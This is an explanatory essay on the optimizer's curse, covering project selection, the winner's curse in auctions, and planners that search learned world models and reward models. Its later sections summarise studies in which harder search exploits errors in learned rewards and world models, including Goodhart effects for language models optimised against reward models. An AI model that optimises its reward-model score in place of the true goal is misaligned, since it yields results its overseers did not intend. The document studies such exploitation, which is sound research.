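# Choosing Among Projects and Searching for Plans in a World Model: Which Corrections for Selection Carry Over

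## Why the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimated value to turn out worse than estimated. It arises when a person or program scores several options with some error and picks the one with the best score, as when a company ranks investment projects or a robot compares ways of moving its arm. This happens even when the errors average zero, because an option is more likely to get the top score when the error in its score is favourable.

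Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, but the observation is older. Keith Brown pointed out in 1974 that a firm that considers many capital projects and funds only a few will tend to earn less than it projected, even if its projections for the whole set are right on average. In 1984 J. R. Harrison and J. G. March described postdecision surprise, their term for the gap between what decision makers expect from a choice and what they get. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, illustrates their argument with a university department that is hiring. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires, and the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations. Smith and Winkler thought that their fellow decision analysts had still not absorbed the point two decades later. They suspected that repeated disappointments help to explain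 why executives distrust the analyses they pay for.

Three quantities need separate names. The true value of an option is the value it would turn out to have if somebody could analyse it without limits of time, data or computing. The estimate is the value that the actual, limited analysis assigns to it beforehand; Smith and Winkler imagine a $50,000 consulting study of a question whose full answer would cost millions. Disappointment is the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value. True value is not the same thing as outcome. A sound investment can fail through bad luck, and a poor one can pay. Over many decisions, though, good and bad luck cancel, and the average shortfall of outcomes against estimates settles at the average disappointment. (Some decision analysts dislike the word "true" here, since the value still depends on what the decision maker believes and wants. It is a label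 for the result of a complete analysis and claims no more than that.)

### Three projects worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three projects, each with a true value of zero. The analyst's estimate of each project is its true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. Each estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that if the analyst studied any one project many times, the estimates would average out to its true value.

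The firm picks the project with the highest estimate. That estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the firm expects a gain from a project that is worth nothing. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and since the true value is zero, the average shortfall is also 0.85. The shortfall scales with the size of the errors, so if the estimates have a standard deviation of $10 million, it averages $8.5 million. It also grows with the number of projects.

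Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints the example and adds a short proof that unbiased estimates always lead to this kind of result, whatever the projects are worth. Call the chosen option c and the option with the highest true value b. Then:

estimate(c) − true(c) ≥ estimate(b) − true(b)

average of the left side ≥ average of the right side = 0

The first line holds because c has the highest estimate and b the highest true value. In the second line, the right side averages zero because b is the same option whatever the errors are, so its overestimates and underestimates cancel. The errors in c's estimate don't cancel this way, because which option becomes c depends on the errors, and an option that the analyst has underestimated will often not be chosen. The average disappointment is zero if b is always chosen, and positive if noise gives another option any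 chance of being chosen.

Three equal projects are the harshest case, since no analysis, however good, could tell them apart. Smith and Winkler therefore also spread the true values out, to −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and left the errors as they were. The disappointment figures that they printed for this case in 2006 were wrong. A consultant, Tim Nieman, drew their attention to the mistake, and in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) they traced it to their simulation and published new numbers. The old ones still circulate: Ben-Haim's notes, twelve years later, reproduce them. A selection of the rows:

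| Separation Δ between true values | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Projects that differ more in value lead to less disappointment, because the best of them is chosen more often and its own estimate is unbiased. Correcting the printed figures makes this effect smaller but does not reverse it. The printed figures imply that a separation as large as the typical error removes about three quarters of the disappointment, but it actually removes little more than a third.

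### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

The row for a separation of 1.0 also shows that selection under noise does two kinds of harm, which people often confuse. With true values of −1, 0 and +1, the firm picks the best project 73% of the time, the middle one about 22% and the worst about 5%. The projects it picks are worth 0.68 on average, but their estimates average 1.22. The difference of 0.54 is the disappointment, the average amount by which the firm overestimated the project it chose. Always picking the best project would have given the firm 1.00, so it also loses an average of 0.32 through wrong choices, and this loss does not appear in any forecast.

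Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, draw this distinction for companies that test several versions of a product on their customers and then adopt the winner. They measure overestimation in two ways, by subtracting from the winning estimate either the true value of the option chosen or the true value of the best option available. The first measure minus the second always equals the regret, which is the value lost by picking a worse option. In the example, that is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32. The figures that Smith and Winkler withdrew, including the 0.22, match the second measure, although disappointment concerns the project the firm chose. This error made the curse look milder than it is, because every wrong choice lowered the number.

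A firm can choose as well as possible and still be quite disappointed by the results. Taking the project with the highest estimate brings in 0.68 on average, compared with zero for picking one of the three at random. No other rule that uses the same estimates does better, provided that the errors are independent and equally large and that nothing known beforehand favours one project over another, because a higher estimate then always goes with a higher expected true value. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the fault lies in a naive estimate of what the decision will bring, not in the decision itself. Berman and colleagues used simulations to compare raw estimates with several methods of correcting for selection, and the raw estimates were best for picking the right option whenever the options differed at all.

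The proviso about equally large errors matters a lot. Suppose the firm adds a fourth option to its three worthless projects, a safe investment that it knows to be worth 0.5. About two thirds of the time, at least one of the three noisy estimates exceeds 0.5, and a firm that takes the highest number then chooses a worthless project over the safe investment. This happens because a lucky error can raise the estimate of a noisy option but not the known value of the safe one. Even in less extreme cases, an option with a rough estimate of 12 can be a worse choice than one with a careful estimate of 10. Smith and Winkler therefore propose adjusting each estimate toward a prior expectation, and adjusting the noisier ones more.

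Even when the ranking is sound, the accuracy of the forecast can matter. A company deciding whether the best new design justifies the cost of replacing the old one needs to know how much better it is, and a finance department budgeting for the proceeds needs to know how large they will be. Someone who will take the best item on the list whatever it is worth can ignore the disappointment.

### The same effect among bidders

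Three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described a similar problem in auctions in 1971. Several oil companies bid for the drilling rights to one tract. The oil is worth the same to whichever company gets it, but nobody knows how much there is, and each company relies on its own experts. Even if the experts are right on average, the company whose experts guessed highest will tend to bid the most and win. The winner of an auction for something worth the same to everyone therefore tends to have overestimated its value, which is called the winner's curse. With three companies and errors like those in the example above, the highest estimate would again be 0.85 too high on average. The engineers thought this was one reason for the poor returns on oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. They also reported that in a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope the winning bids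 came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. The gap suggests that the companies' estimates differed widely, but it doesn't prove that the winners overpaid. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, considers field data of this sort too ambiguous to settle the matter and turns to experiments. In the first of them, by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8. Although the students' guesses averaged only $5.13, the winning bids averaged $10.01.

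Economists use "winner's curse" in more than one way. Thaler distinguishes winners who lose money from winners who get less than the experts predicted, and the second case corresponds to the disappointment of choosing the project with the best estimate. Kagel reserves the term for bidders who fail to allow for what winning implies. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) gives the main difference from choosing among projects: the winner's curse requires competing bidders, while the optimizer's curse requires only a single decision maker who takes the highest estimate. Payment also differs, because a firm that funds a project pays what the project costs regardless of its estimated return, while the winner of a common sealed-bid auction pays its own bid, which rises with its estimate. An overestimate therefore costs the bidder money directly, and bidders who understand this effect bid below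 their estimates.

### How a planner searches a world model

In a third setting, a computer program replaces the analysts. A world model is a program, usually trained on recorded experience, that predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several uses for such models, of which planning is the most direct. A planner runs candidate plans through the model, compares the predicted results and returns the plan that scores best. A plan may be a fixed sequence of actions or a rule for choosing actions as events unfold.

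*Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type of planner for a robot that has to recreate a scene shown in a picture. An encoder first turns the robot's current view and the goal picture into two lists of numbers. The planner then draws a few hundred action sequences at random. For each sequence, the model predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on to the end. The score is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, so the lowest score is best. The planner keeps the best-scoring sequences, draws a new batch at random with the same average and spread, and repeats the process. After a set number of rounds, the robot carries out the result, observes where it has ended up and plans again.

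Even a small system compares many options. LeWM, a world model with 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scores 300 sequences of five actions in each of 30 rounds to produce a single plan. That makes 9,000 sequences and 45,000 calls to the model.

The procedure just described is a form of sampling-based search, which tries many random action sequences and concentrates later tries around those that scored well. Gradient-based search starts from a sequence, uses the model to compute how a small change to each action would alter the score, and shifts the actions in the direction that improves it. The gradient planner in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) revises one sequence this way. Another, in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), revises a batch of sequences, using 100 sequences over 30 steps for one test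 task.

When a planner searches a world model, the score the model predicts for a plan corresponds to a project's estimate, and the plan's true value is what it would bring about, on average, in the real environment. The model makes errors and the planner picks the plan with the best score, so the ingredients of the optimizer's curse are present. Wang and colleagues warn that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In their example, a robot is near an obstacle that is hidden from view. The model no longer tracks the obstacle's position and predicts a clear path, and the planner selects that path. However, Ben-Haim's proof requires that the estimate of the truly best option be unbiased. Training a model on recorded experience does not guarantee that for any particular plan, so the size of the disappointment cannot be inferred from the example of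 the three projects.

The two harms also differ in importance. Many planners use the predicted score only to rank plans. If the model overestimated every plan by the same amount, the robot would act exactly as it would with a perfect model. The ranking causes harm when it puts one plan above another that is actually better, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its definition of model exploitation on such reversals. The forecast's accuracy matters when something else depends on it, such as a rule that lets the robot proceed only if the predicted risk of a collision is low enough.

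The table compares the three settings on the points that determine whether a remedy from one will work in another. The auction entries assume sealed bids and a winner who pays its own bid.

| | Project list | Auction | Planner with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | A few to a few dozen projects, each with its own estimate | One item, with one estimate per bidder | Thousands of action sequences for a single decision in sampling-based search |
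| Source of error | Limited time, data and money for the analysis | Each bidder's experts misjudge the same item | Whatever one trained model has learned wrongly or never met |
| Rivals | None | Other bidders, whose estimates help to decide who wins | None |
| Price | The cost of the project, which does not depend on the estimate of its value | The winner's own bid, which rises with its estimate | None; an overestimate does harm only if it changes the plan or if something else relies on the forecast |
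| Feedback | The outcome of the chosen project, often years later and blurred by luck | What the item proves to be worth, once the winner owns it | A new observation soon after the robot acts, but none for the plans it did not carry out |

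## Choosing from a short list and searching a vast space of plans

A firm compares a handful of projects, while a planner compares thousands of action sequences before a robot moves. If n options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the expected disappointment is the average value of the largest error. No exact formula exists for this average, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation for n from 2 to 100 million, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table lists its results, in units of the errors' standard deviation, beside those of a rougher formula that is common in theoretical work.

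| Number of options n | Average largest error | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 9,000 (the sequences behind one LeWM plan) | 3.83 | 4.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 5.26 |

The rougher formula follows from the normal distribution. The chance that an error exceeds x standard deviations shrinks about as fast as e^(−x²/2), so it takes about e^(x²/2) tries to get one that large. Setting this equal to n and solving for x gives √(2 ln n). The online essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows that this is an upper bound, and a loose one for short lists. It calculates that the average largest error among ten billion options is only 6.4 standard deviations.

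A million options therefore lead to less than six times the disappointment of three, and a firm with 30 proposals already faces about two fifths as much as it would with a million. More options also bring better ones. Suppose that the true values vary too, with the same normal spread as the errors. Half of the winner's lead over the average option is then real, and the other half is disappointment, however long the list. The best-scored of 30 options is worth 1.4 standard deviations more than the average option, and the best-scored of a million is worth 3.4 more, so the longer list is still preferable despite the larger disappointment.

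If the number of options were the only difference, a planner would be little worse off than a large firm. The calculation assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, that all estimates are equally noisy, and that the options exist before anyone scores them, and a planner can violate all three assumptions.

### Errors that are occasionally huge

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, going from 1,000 options to a million makes the largest error about ten times as large, compared with about one and a half times for normal errors.

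In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study language models trained to get high scores from a reward model, a program that has learned from human judgements to score answers. They treat each score as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and ask what the average true value is among options that score above some threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, this average falls back toward the average of all options as the threshold rises. Selecting for very high scores then achieves almost nothing, because such scores are far more likely to come from a large error than from a high true value. If the errors have a tail thinner than any exponential, as normal errors do, and the true values have no upper limit, the average rises without bound as the threshold rises.

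To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two openly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring for language models, although the spread of errors can only be inferred from the spread of scores. It is weak evidence about robots, whose planners score predicted movements. The proofs also require errors to be independent of true value, and the researchers think this assumption fails in practice.

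### Estimates that are not equally noisy

In the earlier example of the safe investment, unequal noise led a firm to the wrong choice even though the errors were thin-tailed. The damage can be far greater. Suppose there are ten options, all with unbiased estimates. Five are worth 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

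The highest estimate among the five good options averages 12.3. Any one bad option beats that figure 37% of the time, and at least one of the five bad options beats it about 90% of the time, so someone who takes the highest estimate gets a bad option about that often. The chosen option has an average estimate of about 99 and an average true value of −17. Picking one of the ten at random would give −5 on average.

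Lengthening the list makes this worse. With one option of each kind, the bad one is chosen only 38% of the time, and picking the highest estimate still does better on average than picking at random (−1.5 against −5). With twenty of each kind, a bad one is almost always chosen. A simulation in the blog post *Visual demonstration of Optimizer’s curse* shows the same pattern. A trader samples forecasts of the profit from selling at various times in a month and picks the time with the highest forecast. If the forecasts are exact, more samples increase the profit. If the forecasts get noisier toward the end of the month, more samples lower the average profit, until selling at a random time would be better.

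A planner with a world model is closer to these examples than to the three equally noisy projects. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search or Scoring?* that the model's errors grow with distance from the training data. A planner that can combine actions freely can propose many sequences unlike anything in that data, and those are the sequences with noisy estimates.

### Candidates that depend on earlier scores

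A firm's projects exist before the analysts score them. In contrast, the cross-entropy method (CEM), the most common form of sampling-based search, draws each new batch of plans around the best-scoring plans in the last batch, so the plans it tries in the second round depend on the scoring errors in the first.

Jia and colleagues prove a bound for a planner that picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, here the distance from the goal, from a set of N. The chosen candidate's real cost exceeds the lowest real cost available by at most the difference between the best candidate's prediction error and the chosen one's. This difference cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the set. On average, the largest and smallest errors each lie within σ√(2 ln N) of zero, where σ measures the size of the errors, so the expected loss from choosing wrongly is at most 2σ√(2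 ln N).

For 9,000 candidates, the bound is 8.5σ. But the proof assumes that the candidate set was fixed without regard to the errors, and that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the real costs. Jia and colleagues state in their supplement that none of these assumptions holds for CEM as people run it. They use the bound to generate predictions to test and don't claim that it guarantees anything.

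An artificial case shows how far the overestimate from an adaptive search can exceed what such a formula predicts. Let a plan consist of 100 numbers between −1 and 1, and let every plan be worth zero. The model makes a small error on each number, adding or subtracting one point per unit, and accidents in the training data decided which. Its estimate of any plan named beforehand is unbiased, since the accidents could have gone either way. A planner that draws a million plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score will overestimate it by about 28 points. A planner that follows the slope of the score moves each number to the end that the model overrates, and overestimates the resulting plan by 100 points after evaluating only a few plans. CEM also moves up this slope, but in smaller steps.

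Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, claims that gradient search implicitly selects from some effective search space, even though it revises one plan at a time and never lists the alternatives. The slope of an estimate is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the error, so a search that climbs the estimate also climbs the error.

The claim leaves open how large the effective space is. A result by Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, supplies a measure. They had in mind scientists who look through their data before deciding which finding to report, and they proved that

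average overestimate ≤ σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the noise, which measures how much the choice depends on accidents in the data. If someone makes the choice before seeing the data, I is zero and so is the bias. If someone takes the highest of m independent, equally good estimates, I equals ln m, and the formula turns into the σ√(2 ln m) of the table. If one option is clearly the best, noise seldom alters the choice and I stays small even on a long list. The proof holds for any way of choosing, adaptive or not, so e^I can serve as the effective number of options.

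In the artificial case, the gradient planner ends at one of 2¹⁰⁰ corners, and random variation in training determines which one, so I is about 69 and the effective number is about 10³⁰. The bound is 118 points, and the actual overestimate is 100. The measure is harder to use for a real planner, because calculating I requires knowing how the chosen plan would change if the model were retrained on fresh data. The bound also covers only errors that vary from one training run to the next, not errors that every run would repeat.

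### What larger searches do in world models

More search helps some planners a lot. In the PushT task, a simulated robot must push a T-shaped block into a given position. *WA-JEPA* (2026) reports that CEM with the LeWM model solves 94% of the paper's PushT tasks after ten rounds, compared with 14% after one. Extra rounds help little, though, if the score is a poor guide to which plans will succeed. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) reports that, on a different selection of PushT tasks, going from one round to thirty raised success only from 1.6% to 2.3% when the score measured distance to the final goal. When the planner aimed at a learned target instead, the same increase raised success from 3.9% to 52.3%.

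Jia and colleagues compared predicted and real results by making the CEM search four times larger and running the chosen plans in the simulator, using two public world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. On PushT, where most failures occurred because the search never tried a good plan, successes out of 96 rose from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks with each model. The real cost fell on only 48 of them with DINO-WM and 53 with JEPA-WM, which is no better than chance.

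A larger CEM run also samples in different places, so Jia and colleagues added a test that changed only the length of the list. For each of 168 Metaworld tasks, they took 30 short stretches of recorded demonstrations and executed them all. At least one of the 30 solved the task in 95% of cases, and choosing by real cost would have solved 80%. The models' choices solved about 55% when the list had between 5 and 12 stretches, but fell to 50% and 52% with all 30. A random stretch solved 45%. The drop is small, but it means that these models failed to benefit from most of the extra options.

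DINO-WM's forecasts show the effect of selection most clearly. On Metaworld, the model typically predicted a cost 0.58 too high for a plan known to work. For the one with the lowest predicted cost among 100 demonstration stretches, the prediction was 0.14 too high. For the one with the lowest predicted cost among CEM's final candidates, it was 0.29 too low. Part of the change probably comes from distance to the training data, since CEM may try plans unlike any demonstration, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of the number of candidates.

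### Harder search against a learned reward

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used better controls to measure the effect of harder search. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The error in their experiments is mainly in a learned reward, not in a world model's predictions. The planner tries its plans in the true simulator, so its predictions of the robot's movement are exact. A small neural network, the scorer, estimates how good the movement is. It was trained on pairs of clips that a person or a program had compared.

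The planner uses model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. At each step it starts from the plan of a cloned policy, a program that imitates recorded behaviour. It draws 256 random variations of that plan, each 20 steps long, and executes the first action of their weighted average. A plan's weight is proportional to e^(score/λ), so as λ falls from a large value towards zero, the weights go from nearly equal to concentrated on the single best-scored plan. Hard search (λ = 0.01) therefore puts more weight on the top scores than gentle search (λ = 3), but uses the same number of plans.

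The tasks are simulated. HalfCheetah and Hopper are running and hopping robots, and crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. The comparisons for these tasks came from a noisy program or, for the drawer and the plate, from the two researchers, who did not know which clip was better. As a control, the same planner also ran with the true reward. The table gives average true returns, where higher is better.

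| Task and source of the comparisons | Cloned policy alone | True reward, hard search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 by program | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 300 by a person | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, 500 by program | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

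With a learned reward, hard search did worse than gentle search in every row and worse than the cloned policy without any planner. The largest loss was on the drawer with human comparisons, where the return fell 76%, from 898 to 216, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. With the true reward, hard search beat the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper. Harder search lowered the return on Hopper even with the true reward, because the robot tended to fall over after the 20 steps that a plan covers. Errors in the learned reward therefore explain only part of the loss on Hopper.

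The usual quality check, agreement with labels on comparisons held back from training, did not reveal the problem. The scorers agreed with the labels 75% to 97% of the time, and the scorer with the highest agreement, which was trained on human comparisons of the drawer, led to the worst result. Held-out clips come from the same source as the training clips, while the planner has to rank its own 256 variations of one plan. The drawer scorer with 500 comparisons agreed with 88% of the held-out ones, but its scores for the planner's variations had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns.

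For the human comparisons, Bakshi and Bose traced part of the problem to the 55 of 300 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they dropped the 55 and ordered the rest by true return, it never opened the drawer. Dropping 55 random pairs instead did no such harm. A planner that compares small variations needs the order of close cases, which people find hardest to judge.

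Increasing the number of programmed comparisons to 2,000 made hard search safe on the drawer task (a return of 948, against 899 for gentle search), but on the plate task the return still fell from 977 to 319. Comparing clips of the planner's own behaviour helped more than any other remedy tested.

The exception was the window-opening task, where hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many comparisons the scorer was trained on. Randomly varying the cloned plan lowers the return only slightly on this task, and even an imperfect scorer can find better-than-average variations. On the other tasks, variation lowers the return more, and the scorers recover only part of the loss.

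Selection can do harm even with a short list. In a simpler test, the robot considered N noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action and took the one with the best score. When the scorer was trained on 500 programmed comparisons, this did worse than a single noisy action on the plate at N = 4, and on both the plate and the drawer once N reached 16. If the scoring errors were independent and normal with equal variance, picking the best of 16 options would overestimate the chosen action's value by less than two standard deviations and wouldn't make the choice worse. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every N.

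In a check closer to the world-model setting, Bakshi and Bose replaced the simulator inside the planner with dynamics learned from recorded data. Moving from gentle to hard search then lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task. With the true reward, hard search through the same learned dynamics still beat the cloned policy on both tasks, so most of the harm again came from the scorer. This is evidence that planners exploit a faulty score, but it is little evidence of how strongly they exploit faulty predictions of movement.

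The same study contains a worst-case calculation. Suppose that someone knows only σ, the spread of the error across N plans. An error that is the same for all plans drops out. The worst arrangement concentrates the rest on the plan that wins, which then has an overestimate of σ√(N−1) relative to the average plan. The gain that hard search can guarantee is therefore

(top score − average score) − σ√(N−1).

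With 256 plans, the second term is 16σ, while the best of 256 normally distributed scores exceeds the average by only about 2.8 times the scores' standard deviation. The guarantee is therefore positive only if σ is less than about 18% of that standard deviation. With a million plans, the limit drops below 0.5%, because the best score's lead over the average grows much more slowly than the second term. If the errors are independent and normal, the average overestimate for a million plans is 4.87σ, compared with a worst case of 1,000σ. Bakshi and Bose use the same calculation to derive a rule for how hard a planner should search.

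### Gradient search compared with sampling

MPPI and CEM only sample action sequences. By Yudkowsky's argument, a planner that follows gradients might exploit a model's errors more efficiently, as happened in the artificial case of the 100 numbers. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes this exploitation as a regular problem. Nothing keeps a gradient planner near the behaviour in the training data, so it often arrives at action sequences for which the model's predictions are badly wrong. Small errors also build up as the model predicts further ahead.

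Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for such a difference and found none. In two simulated tasks, a robot had to reach goals without touching hazards, using a world model trained only on recordings. The gradient planner took a plan from a small sampling search and improved it by repeatedly solving a simplified version of the planning problem around the current plan. Younger compared it with MPPI and CEM, both run with very large sampling budgets of six rounds of 65,536 to 120,000 sequences for every decision. For each executed plan, Younger subtracted the return the robot received from the return the model had predicted.

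Every planner was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. The gradient planner's optimism was within the samplers' range at 10 and 20 steps. At 30 steps it was more optimistic than the samplers by 0.02 to 0.05, too little to distinguish from chance. Younger expected some optimism from all planners, because training had deliberately fitted the model's long-term values toward the better outcomes in the data. If the optimism came from this training and was nearly the same for every plan, it would be little evidence about the effect of selection.

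The comparison also favoured gradients in several ways. The networks were designed to be smooth, with limits on how sharply their outputs could change, and the gradient planner started from a plan that sampling had already found. Without that start, it became the most optimistic planner at 20 and 30 steps. Each action had only two numbers, which leaves gradients less room than a many-jointed robot would. The samplers it was compared with also searched extremely hard, so a tie with them does not show that gradient search is harmless. The samplers gained little from the extra search. On the first task, sampling 128 times as many sequences raised MPPI's return from 0.87 to 1.15 but left CEM's about the same, and CEM touched hazards more often.

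Sampling can also drift away from the data. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, followed one CEM search on PushT. The search lowered the predicted cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 the model predicted for an expert's solution, while its largest action grew to 2.3 times the expert's. They argue that the failure does not depend on the type of search and can arise whenever a planner concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) likewise found that both CEM and MPPI can produce plans that succeed only in the model's predictions. On this evidence, switching from gradients to sampling does not reliably prevent model exploitation.

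## Independent errors and errors that come from one model

The averages given so far for the largest error assume that the options' errors are independent. A planner's estimates all come from one model, so their errors tend to be correlated. For instance, a model that underestimates friction will overrate most plans that slide a block across a table. When a planner chooses among equally good plans, this correlation lowers the average disappointment, even though shared errors don't partly cancel as independent ones do.

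To see why, write the error in the estimate of plan i as a sum:

error(i) = shared error + plan-specific error(i)

The shared error is the same random number for every plan compared. The plan-specific errors are independent of it and of one another. If each plan's total error has variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation) and the total errors of any two plans have correlation ρ, the shared error has variance ρσ² and each plan-specific error has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

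Adding the same number to every estimate leaves their order unchanged. If all plans are equally good, the planner therefore picks the one with the largest plan-specific error, and overestimates it by that error plus the shared one. The shared error averages zero, so with normally distributed errors

expected disappointment = σ√(1 − ρ) × m(n),

where m(n) is the average largest value among n independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the result in units of σ.

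| Correlation ρ between errors | 3 options | 30 options | 9,000 options | 1,000,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 2.04 | 3.83 | 4.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.71 | 3.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 1.21 | 1.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

When the plans' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average disappointment is about two thirds smaller than with independent errors, however long the list. Choosing from a million such plans leads to as much disappointment on average as choosing from ten plans with independent errors.

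Smith and Winkler expected positive correlation in ordinary business decisions too. In a passage that Ben-Haim reprints, they point out that rival schemes for developing an oil field may all rest on one estimate of the oil in place. They illustrate the effect of correlation with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the firm overestimates its choice by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overestimate is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the firm overestimates its choice every time because one estimate is always too high.

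Correlation between true values has the opposite effect. It brings the options closer together, which increases disappointment, as Smith and Winkler found in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their corrected figures for three projects are an example. The next table combines the two effects for 30 options whose true values and errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and gives both results in units of that standard deviation.

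| Correlation between true values | Correlation between errors | Expected disappointment | True value of the choice above the average option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The last row is the closest to a planner that compares small variations of one plan, since such variations tend to have similar results and similar errors. The disappointment and the benefit of choosing are both a third of what they are in the first row, so half of the winner's apparent lead is still error.

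### One shared error for every decision

An average over possible shared errors does not show what happens when the same error recurs. Suppose a firm makes 100 decisions, each among 30 equally good options whose errors are correlated at 0.9, and commissions a separate study for each decision. Each study has its own shared error, positive in some and negative in others, so the shared errors largely cancel over 100 decisions. The firm's average disappointment will be about 0.65σ, give or take 0.1σ.

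If one model instead supplies the estimates for all 100 decisions, with the same shared error each time, the average disappointment is 0.65σ plus that error. The shared error has a standard deviation of 0.95σ, and making more decisions does not reduce it. For nearly one in five such models, the average disappointment would exceed 1.5σ. About one in four would underestimate values by so much that the chosen options would, on average, turn out better than estimated.

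This matters when a plan is compared with something the model has not scored, but not when the planner only ranks plans. Suppose the robot may also stay where it is, which its owner knows to be worth 0, and each of the 30 plans is really worth −σ. The robot should then stay. With independent errors, it moves more than 99% of the time, because at least one plan gets an estimate above 0. With errors correlated at 0.9, it moves a little over a third of the time.

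That is a large improvement on average, but if the shared error never changes, the mistakes are concentrated in some of the models. Roughly a third of the models would send the robot out on nearly every occasion, and most of the rest would almost never do so. A fleet of robots that all run the same model would make the mistake together. A limit on predicted risk has the same weakness, because a shared error raises or lowers the estimated risk of every plan relative to the limit.

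### Errors that plans share with their neighbours

The formula uses the same ρ for every pair of plans. In a learned model, similar plans probably share more of their error than dissimilar ones. For example, if the training data contained few pushes from the left, the model may overestimate the value of all pushes from the left and estimate the value of pushes from the right correctly.

Slepian's lemma, a theorem from 1962, covers such uneven patterns. The blog post *on Slepian's lemma and Gaussian comparison* explains the idea that the more independent a set of normally distributed variables is, the larger their expected maximum. More exactly, suppose two sets of such errors have zero means and the same variances. If each pair in the first set has a correlation at least as high as the corresponding pair in the second, the expected largest error in the first set is no greater than in the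 second.

Duchemin's *Slepian and Gordon Theorems with application* also states a later version by Fernique, which compares the average squared difference between the errors of each pair. If every such difference in one set of errors is no larger than the corresponding difference in another, the first set's expected maximum is no larger either. An error common to all plans cancels out of these differences, and it doesn't affect which plan is chosen. The theorem also lets the simple formula serve as an upper limit when correlations vary. If no two plans' errors have a correlation below ρ, the expected disappointment from a fixed list of equally good plans is at most σ√(1 − ρ) × m(n).

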